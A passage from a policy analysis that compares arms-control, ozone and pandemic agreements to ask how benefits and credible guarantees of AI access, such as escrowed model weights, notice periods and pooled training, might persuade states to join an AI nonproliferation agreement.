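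But the money came slowly. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reports that India had expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million by June 1995. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* later put India's receipts at about $40 million. India stayed in the protocol anyway, perhaps because leaving would have exposed it to the trade limits. Some governments used the shortage as a reason to delay. In 1999, Malaysia indicated that it would have to postpone its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

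The fund also created a bad incentive. Developing members could legally increase their use of CFCs until July 1999, when the protocol froze it at the average level of 1995 to 1997. A country that used more in those years could use more later, and could expect the fund to pay for closing whatever it had built. China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The committee disallowed this kind of funding and also excluded any plant built after August 1995. An AI agreement that compensated states for closing large data centres would need a similar cut-off date, set before governments had time to build more.

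In 2000, DeSombre thought it an open question whether the large developing countries would give up these chemicals, but they had largely stopped making and using CFCs by the 2010 deadline. The best-known breach came later. Scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The violators were caught partly because CFCs accumulate in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

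Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy this success. The change replaced one group of chemicals with another, and consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerators used. Every country also had to give up the chemicals entirely, so they did not argue over shares. These are good reasons for caution, but the low cost was not obvious at the start. DuPont, the main American producer, had stopped looking for most CFC substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits seemed likely. DeSombre argues that the prospect of regulation created the market that made the substitutes worth developing.

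AI limits might have a similar effect if companies that could not train larger general models put more effort into specialised tools for medicine or farming. But substitutes for CFCs did the same job without the harm, while the closest substitute for a banned frontier model would be another model with similar abilities, which the agreement would presumably ban too.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

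The CWC took effect in 1997. Members must destroy any chemical weapons they have and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article XI contains the same promise of peaceful exchange as the BWC's Article X, and also bars members from keeping trade restrictions on each other that are incompatible with the convention. Importers and the Australia Group have disagreed over what counts as incompatible, much as they have under the BWC.

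The OPCW also helps members use chemistry for peaceful purposes, for instance by training their chemists. Wasil and colleagues see this help as an incentive to take part. It is useful to laboratories in poorer countries, but it is small compared with what a country's chemical industry could lose if the country stayed out of the treaty.

That loss comes from the convention's trade rules, which are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. Members may not supply outsiders with nerve agents or other chemicals on the first list. Since 2000 they have also not been allowed to trade with outsiders in chemicals on the second list, some of which have ordinary industrial uses. They may supply outsiders with chemicals on the third list, which includes some that industry uses in large quantities, if the outsider's government certifies that the purpose is peaceful.

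These rules influenced even the United States. American chemical companies warned that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the convention, and the Senate approved it five days before it took effect. Access to technology matters least to a leading power, but it may still need customers abroad, and a penalty that threatens its exporters gives them a reason to lobby for joining.

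But the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons. By then most armies saw them as less useful than other weapons, so giving them up was a smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons would have been. The trade limits probably helped persuade doubtful senators, but they very likely would not have been enough if American generals had considered the weapons essential.

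The Chemical Weapons Convention's benefits for members have not been enough to bring in the remaining hold-outs. Israel and Egypt are staying out for reasons other than access to chemicals. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, and Egypt refuses to join while Israel remains outside the NPT.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over the stockpile it declared, but it hid part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. This fits Verdier's argument that a state that joins under pressure has no reward to lose if it cheats. Syria was also subject to inspections, so neither inspection nor the threat of force guaranteed compliance.

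Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the models for their proposed limits on computing power, and emphasise legal instruments, verification and co-operation between institutions. The convention's limits on trade with non-members would also be relevant, since a similar rule for AI chips would give chip exporters a reason to want their governments to join the agreement.

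### Agreements that offered members little

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. Most countries had already given up nuclear testing under the NPT, so joining requires almost nothing new of them. Members receive data from a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and some use it for tsunami warnings. The data is a real benefit, but nobody suggests that it is why 187 countries have signed.

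The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Nine have not. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed only, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ratification rates for states with and without nuclear weapons show how much the cost of restraint matters:

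| Group | States | Ratified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Other states | About 187 | 176 | 94% |

A technical assistance fund for members would probably not have closed this gap, because it would not have addressed the objections of India or of the American senators who voted the treaty down in 1999. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it wanted to keep its nuclear options open. The senators doubted that inspectors could detect small explosions and that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests.

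The test-ban treaty's failure to enter into force is also partly due to how it was drafted. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and the test-ban treaty had more than that within five years. Under the same rule, it would have been in force for over two decades, though still without several of the states that matter most.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it is not in force. Between 1999 and the end of 2025, North Korea was the only state that openly tested a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan have each observed a moratorium since their tests in 1998, although neither has signed the treaty. States can comply with a treaty's limits without joining it, as long as they see no advantage in being the first to break them.

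The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of suppliers, founded in 1987, that restricts exports of missiles and the parts to make them. The strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Like the Australia Group, the regime has no treaty and makes no binding decisions. Its guidelines apply to exports to members as well as outsiders, so membership brings no right to buy rocket technology.

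Even so, one important supplier, Russia, received benefits in return for co-operating. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions over a Russian plan to sell rocket engine technology to India. The next year Russia agreed to limit the sale and follow the regime's rules, while the United States opened the commercial satellite-launch market to Russian rockets and brought Russia into the space station project. Russia joined the regime in 1995. A regime without a benefit clause can therefore still depend on a benefit given bilaterally to a state whose exports matter.

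China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it because some doubted its export controls. North Korea was never likely to join, and it sold missiles to several countries that the members refused to supply. The regime made missiles harder and more expensive to obtain, but it could not stop a determined buyer who had another seller.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 requires much less and has about four times as many members. Members make legally non-binding promises to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, publish information on their programmes and notify one another before launches. Under the code, states should not be excluded from the peaceful benefits of space, but no state is obliged to share them. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have all stayed out, so most members have no long-range missiles to declare.

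UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds all states without requiring them to join. The Council adopted it in April 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani-led network that had sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. States must pass laws, secure materials, and control their borders and exports to keep weapons of mass destruction, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state actors. States that need help can ask for it, and others may offer it, but there is no guaranteed fund.

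States did not always act on their obligations. Governments were supposed to report on their measures within six months, yet 17 had not sent a first report by 2016. Many small countries had few relevant materials and too few officials to draft the laws, so they probably failed to report more often because they lacked staff than because they objected. Some governments also complained that fifteen Council members were legislating for everyone else.

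A similar resolution on AI could bind Kenya without offering it anything. The United States and China could each veto it, so it could hardly restrain either of them against its will. It would still depend on Kenyan officials to inspect data centres, and they might do that better with money and training.

### The talks on sharing pathogens

In the Pandemic Agreement, developing countries have samples of new viruses and genetic sequences that richer countries want. Vaccine makers need both, and outbreaks often begin in countries with few vaccine factories. In 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sharing samples of bird flu, after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not obtain. This led to a 2011 WHO framework for influenza, under which companies that use the samples sign contracts promising vaccines, money or other help.

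The Pandemic Agreement would extend this idea to other diseases. WHO members adopted the main text on 20 May 2025 but left the details of its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system to an annex. Article 12 puts the sharing of samples and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make available to WHO 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, donating at least half of that share and offering the rest at affordable prices. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex.

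The main dispute is over when a user of samples becomes legally committed. Developing countries want companies and laboratories to register and sign standard contracts with WHO. Developed countries have resisted this and pressed for rapid sharing, in some versions with anonymous users, according to the Hindustan Times article *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries object that they would hand over data with no enforceable claim to the resulting products.

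Genetic sequences, like model weights, cannot be taken back once shared, so a country that shares a sequence before agreeing a contract negotiates after giving up most of its leverage. But the European Union and other industrialised countries have a reasonable concern, reported in Buder (2026), *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, that full obligations from the earliest stage of research could slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to obtain samples outside the system. For example, a university group that only wants to compare two viruses has no vaccines to promise in return for access.

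More than 80 countries proposed draft contracts in December 2025, but negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. The Assembly also instructed them to develop "legally binding contracts", which makes a purely voluntary system unlikely. In July, negotiators considered two designs. The Africa Group's design would let countries that provide samples keep control of the material and raw data, while the EU's would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both include binding contracts, so the two sides now disagree more about whom the contracts should bind, and when, than about whether to have them.

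Opinions of the talks have varied. In September the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Developing countries opened the next round by calling again for binding contracts. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026), written for a group that supports the developing countries' demands, described that round as calm and slowly converging. Delegates were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential.

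The ninth round of talks on the annex ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed text. Its co-chair, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, said there had been significant progress on both access and benefits (quoted in Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). As of December 2026, three more rounds are planned for January, February and March 2027, and members aim to adopt the annex in May. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left WHO in January 2026 and is not expected to join the agreement.

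The talks show, as the speeches on AI at the United Nations did not, that developing countries can make access a condition when they hold something valuable. They also show that specific promises take much longer to negotiate than vague ones. Governments wrote the "fullest possible exchange" into two weapons treaties fairly quickly, partly because it committed them to so little. They have spent nearly a year and a half on the pathogen annex, and in the meantime no one can join the agreement it belongs to.

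### Which states a benefit can persuade

A large membership is poor evidence that benefits work, because states readily join an agreement that requires little of them. The test-ban treaty and the Hague Code have many signatories, but both lack the states whose weapons they were mainly meant to address.

A state's reasons for refusing a treaty help show whether benefits could persuade it to join. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol mainly because complying would be expensive and they thought richer countries should pay, a problem that money could solve. India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Egypt the Chemical Weapons Convention, over security and unequal treatment, and no one has found a payment that would change their minds. Access to civilian AI would similarly have a better chance of persuading a government worried about its economy than one that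 feared a rival's military.

These agreements don't show what a fund achieves without a penalty, or a penalty without a fund. The Montreal Protocol has both, the CWC has trade limits and only modest assistance, and the test-ban treaty has almost neither. Italy and Japan joined the NPT largely to keep their nuclear supplies, which suggests that penalties alone can work on states that depend on imports. In 1989, China and India could make their own CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's trade limits had much less effect on them. Most countries today depend on imported AI chips, much as Italy depended on imported nuclear supplies, while China is moving towards the self-sufficiency it had in CFCs.

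Compliance seems to depend more on how a benefit is delivered than on its size. The Multilateral Fund could refuse a country's next project if the country abused the last one. Hosted access and subsidised computing power could work the same way, but a supplier that handed over model weights when a state joined would have nothing left to withhold.

The countries with the least leverage also gained from the Montreal Protocol. Most of the more than 100 countries that received projects could never have threatened the ozone layer by themselves, but they benefited because China and India demanded a fund for developing countries in general. Kenya might benefit from an AI agreement in the same way if India or Brazil held out for common terms. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a less encouraging precedent, because Russia settled for a private deal with the United States, which owed other countries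 nothing.

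## Whether a promise of AI access would be believed

A supplier that delivers a benefit in instalments can keep members compliant by withholding the next one, but it can also withhold it for unrelated reasons. Hosted access to AI is the extreme case because the provider can end it within hours. This makes it safer to share than chips or weights, but less valuable to a recipient such as a health ministry.

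How much less depends on how likely the recipient thinks a cut-off is. In the earlier joining example, a middle power gained 2 in security, lost 9 by accepting the limits and valued access at 8, so it joined. Suppose it now thinks the supplier will keep the promise only with probability *q*. With no penalty for staying out, it joins if:

2 + 8*q* > 9

It must therefore be more than 87.5% sure that the supplier will keep its promise. If a cut-off would also do it 4 units of harm, because its hospitals had come to depend on the service, it must be about 92% sure. The numbers are made up, but they show how a fairly small doubt can make a generous offer not worth accepting.

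### Promises that either side could break

Economists call this a commitment problem. One party will later have a reason to break its promise, and the other foresees this, so the two never make a deal that would have helped both.

Either party can go back on the deal once it has what it wanted. After a country has closed its own AI programme and its researchers have left, the supplier can raise the price, add conditions or stop providing access. The country can also leave the agreement once it holds the chips or weights.

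Small steps make the promise easier to believe, as in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader hands over one discovery at a time. But a provider can suspend a model and restore it a week later, which is too little time for a country to rebuild a research programme. The MIRI draft protects only against the recipient. Its exit rules bind a state that leaves, but the owner of a closed model may stop serving a member at any time.

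### Fuel for Tarapur

The best-documented precedent is nuclear. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply low-enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India accepted safeguards on the fuel and promised to use only American enriched uranium there until 1993, according to the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), the record of a debate in India's lower house. India did not produce enriched uranium itself, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai had told the Lok Sabha in 1978.

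American fuel deliveries to India slowed from 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. In March 1978 Congress passed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which gave foreign buyers until September 1980 to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors or lose American fuel. India refused, arguing that a new domestic law could not change an agreement already in force. Congress had a serious reason for the law, since India had made the material for its 1974 explosive in a reactor that used American heavy water. But India had not promised in 1963 to open its other facilities.

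In June 1980 President Jimmy Carter tried to keep the supply going by overruling the commission that licenses American nuclear exports and approving two shipments of fuel, nearly 40 tonnes in all. ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium* recounts that the House of Representatives voted against him, but the Senate allowed the sale by 48 votes to 46 after he telephoned about half a dozen senators. Only one shipment arrived. In April 1981 American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further fuel, and suggested ending the agreement by mutual consent.

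Carter's argument to Congress shows why India had some leverage. If the United States broke the agreement, India could claim it was free to reprocess its used American fuel, which contained plutonium. A ministry that uses a hosted model has nothing comparable to use as leverage.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over the fuel deliveries on the 1963 terms. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which India had already refused to promise the Americans, as the foreign minister explained in Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France and India announced a deal that November. French fuel kept the Tarapur station running, but France eventually made much the same demand as the United States had. As the arrangement neared its end, France indicated that it might extend it if India signed the NPT, according to India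 Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

The law that ended the American supply also promised "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries with suitable nonproliferation policies. It told the president to seek an international fuel authority and to propose a stockpile that could run a hundred large reactors for a year. Countries would benefit only if they accepted full inspection and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control. This would have been a real bargain over access, but Congress had used the same law to change the terms of an existing one.

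The Department of Energy was building more enrichment capacity, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that this would not resolve foreign doubts about American reliability. Spare data centres would likewise do little to reassure a government that feared an American order restricting exports.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's board did not approve any multilateral fuel guarantee until after 2008, when it had twelve proposals before it. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, compares the three main guarantees that followed:

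| Guarantee | What backs it | Who judges the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | 120 tonnes of uranium, about two reactor loads, which Russia owns and pays for | The IAEA's director general | Russia has to hand over the fuel |
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes, about one reactor load, which the IAEA owns | The IAEA's director general | It could supply only one large reactor |
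| British-led enrichment bond | A supplier government's binding promise to issue export licences | The IAEA's director general certifies the buyer | No court can punish a supplier that breaks it |

The bank in Kazakhstan opened in December 2019, nine years after the board approved it. Donors gave $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett through the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The IAEA expects the money to last at least twenty years. The stock is enough to load a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor once, or to refuel it three times, since operators replace only part of the fuel at a time.

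The IAEA treats the bank as a last resort. A state can draw on it only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a power reactor and the state cannot get fuel commercially or from another government. The state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA's latest report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the board must not be considering any safeguards issue in that state. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It cannot enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the IAEA agrees.

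The promise of fuel from the IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan is more credible than the Tarapur contract because the IAEA has already bought the uranium and no supplier's legislature has to approve its release. The director general applies criteria that the board set beforehand. A hostile government could falsely accuse the applicant of breaking its safeguards, but a majority of the 35-member board could reject the accusation. The IAEA also arranged transit through Russia and China, according to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the reserve would be of little use if its neighbours could block shipments.

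The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody had requested any of the fuel since the bank opened, according to the storage site's operator. This is probably mainly because the ordinary market works. World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an industry document, states that the market has never failed to keep the world's nuclear power running. The bank's conditions also exclude some states likely to need help. India would not have qualified in 1980 because it did not allow inspection of every facility. The bank protects a state if a supplier cuts it off for political reasons unrelated to safeguards, but not if the dispute is over safeguards.

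An unused reserve may still reassure governments. Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low enriched uranium* reports that Sam Nunn, the former American senator who led the project, hoped it would encourage countries not to enrich uranium themselves. It is hard to tell whether it has done so. Harvey expected such guarantees to reassure states that wanted only electricity, but not to restrain a state that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb.

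The bank also does not require anyone to give up enrichment. At the 2010 NPT conference, the Non-Aligned Movement rejected attempts to discourage nuclear activities by calling them sensitive, and its members held fourteen seats on the IAEA's board. Supporters got the guarantees approved by asking for little beyond the safeguards that NPT members already owed. The bank is therefore a fairly credible promise of access, but it secures no new restraint in return. The Congressional Research Service (2009) left open whether offers of supply would be attractive enough for developing states to forgo their own fuel plants.

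### How to guarantee access to AI

*Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Vologodskaya, 2026) describes how inspectors had to recertify the bank's sixty cylinders in 2023 and 2024, using ultrasound to look for cracks. The uranium inside was still as useful as when it arrived in 2019. OpenAI's leading language model that year was GPT-2, which would be useless as a national reserve today. Any guarantee of AI access has to account for how quickly models become outdated.

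Using several suppliers is the best way to keep models up to date, because each supplier updates its own. However, American AI companies are all subject to the same Commerce Department, so Kenya would be safe from an American order only if one of its suppliers were Chinese or European. It would also have to keep its software working with more than one model. A nonproliferation agreement could weaken this protection. If suppliers agreed on common conditions, as nuclear exporters did after 1974, a country that lost one supplier might lose them all.

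An international body could own computing capacity, as the IAEA owns the uranium in its fuel bank. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the bank's $150 million would buy about 4,800 H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The body would need to replace the chips within a few years and would also need models to run on them. A German proposal of 2008 suggests how it might get them. The proposal would have put an enrichment plant on territory under IAEA administration and kept the technology secret from the countries that financed the plant. A similar site could run a supplier's model without letting members copy the weights. But Harvey considered even the uranium version a distant prospect, because running it would have been a large new task for the IAEA.

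Recipients would have stronger protection if a neutral holder kept a copy of the model's weights in escrow and used it only if the supplier broke its promise. If the holder ran the model itself, it could still refuse dangerous requests, and service could continue even if the supplier's government ordered a shutdown, provided the copy was already abroad. Suppliers would have good reasons to object, because each copy is another target for thieves, and if a government suspended a model because its safeguards had failed, the escrow copy would have the same flaw. A supplier that planned to withdraw could also stop depositing new versions, which would soon leave the recipient with access only to an outdated model.

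A notice period is much easier to grant. The 1978 law gave India more than two years' warning, whereas Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the order in June 2026. Six months would let a hospital move to another model, and the old one would still be useful for most of that time. Six months would not be enough for a country to restart a research programme it had abandoned. A supplier would also need an exception for emergencies, ideally one that suspended only the dangerous functions.

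Agreed grounds for suspension would limit the use of that exception, though an undefined ground such as "national security" would permit suspension for almost any reason. RUSI asks who decides which users get access, by what published criteria, and what recourse excluded users have. The fuel bank's criteria work because inspectors can check most of them. An AI agreement could similarly allow suspension for training above an agreed limit, or for serious misuse that the recipient's government refused to stop.

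A supplier can also fail to deliver on time without suspending supply. The Indian foreign minister complained that some Tarapur shipments were so late that the delays "almost amount to default". Uranium is still usable when it arrives late, but a supplier that kept offering a two-year-old AI model would meet the wording of its promise while providing little of the intended benefit. The agreement would have to set a maximum gap, for example that members never fall more than six months behind the version on sale in the supplier's own country.

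An independent review panel would need to rule within weeks, and service should continue in the meantime unless the supplier could show an emergency. The dispute over Tarapur ran from March 1978 to November 1982. Over a period that long, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability would fall to 1/128 of its starting level, at the rate CNAS cites of halving every eight months. Even a panel that could not enforce its rulings might help. Harvey argues that a government that refused fuel to a buyer the IAEA had certified would open itself to the accusation that it was acting for political reasons.

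Companies can also offer some protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services. The promise is useful because an American company can challenge an American order more easily than a foreign ministry can, though the company might still have to obey the order while the case continued.

All these guarantees would be easier to keep if an agreement stopped frontier training everywhere, because a model in escrow would stay close to the best available. They would be hardest to keep if the leading countries continued developing AI while other countries held back, which is also when those other countries would most want a guarantee.

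### The argument that access is only leased

*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, published in Pakistan's Express Tribune in July 2026, is one of the sharper statements of this distrust. It argues that American nuclear expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", rather than really shared, and that American offers of "sovereign" AI built on American chips and models are revocable in the same way. A university or health system cannot base its plans on rules that a single Commerce Department memo can change.

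Several of the essay's facts are wrong. It dates Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to April 1953, eight months too early. It also describes the speech as an offer to countries that accepted American oversight, but Eisenhower proposed an international agency. The essay confuses two Nvidia chips. The 25% charge applied to the H200, not the H20, and Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, not in 2026. The essay also describes the models suspended in June as already embedded in classrooms, laboratories and companies around the world, although Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

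The main argument holds despite these errors. The speech did not put recipients under American control, but the Tarapur agreement tied India to American fuel, and Congress then changed the conditions. "Leased" may even overstate how secure access to hosted AI is. A tenant normally has a fixed term, a notice period and a court to appeal to, and the foreign users of Fable 5 had none of these. "Leased" fits chips less well, since they keep working after a dispute, and it hardly fits open-weight models at all.

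### Building models together

A government that distrusts its suppliers can try to do without them. Two days after the June order, the European AI Forum, a federation that represents over 3,000 AI companies and researchers, complained in a press release, *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), that Europeans had received no warning and had no right of appeal. It called for a summit on AI sovereignty, triple the public funding for European models, and an audit of how far public authorities depend on foreign AI. The federation is not neutral, since its members would receive some of that money, but its complaint about process is accurate.

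Other regions are building their own models, partly to suit local languages. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Such projects can reduce dependence for everyday tasks, but none replaces a frontier model for finding software flaws.

In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the more ambitious proposal that mid-sized countries pool their chips, electricity, researchers and data to train frontier models together. They argue that a country such as Sweden otherwise has two bad options: it can depend on foreign AI, or it can use less AI and risk falling behind economically and militarily. A few countries would start the partnership and others would join later. Sweden could contribute low-carbon power and researchers, and other members could contribute larger stocks of chips. Every member would have guaranteed access to the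 models and a say in their training.

Until recently the partners would have had to put an enormous number of chips in one place, which would have needed more power than any single European site can provide. Newer methods, known as distributed training, let data centres in different countries work on the same training run. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. Pooling also would not increase Europe's operational AI computing power, which is only about a tenth of that of the United States.

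The partners would still have to buy their chips abroad, mostly from American companies. They would be less dependent than under hosted access, but a halt in sales would become serious as their existing chips became outdated.

The members would also have to trust one another. Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk is a discouraging precedent for junior partners. Kazakh and Ukrainian companies each held 10% of the shares when Harvey wrote, but Russia had reserved a permanent majority for itself. Shareholders received dividends and preferential service, but Ukraine's small stake in a plant on Russian territory guaranteed it nothing once the two countries were at war. Distributed training might reduce this danger for an AI partnership, since no single host would control all the chips. But each member would also need its own copy of the finished weights, and the extra copies would make theft harder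 to prevent.

Anyone who wants fewer frontier developers would see such a partnership as an unwelcome result of unreliable supply. Fears of a fuel cut-off have similarly given states a reason, or a pretext, to enrich their own uranium. The MIRI draft would prohibit the partnership's large training runs, while Belfield's agreement could allow them if the members met its safeguards. A better guarantee of access might persuade some governments to drop the idea, but it would probably not persuade Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. They also want influence over how developers train and test frontier models, which a buyer would not get from even the most reliable supplier.
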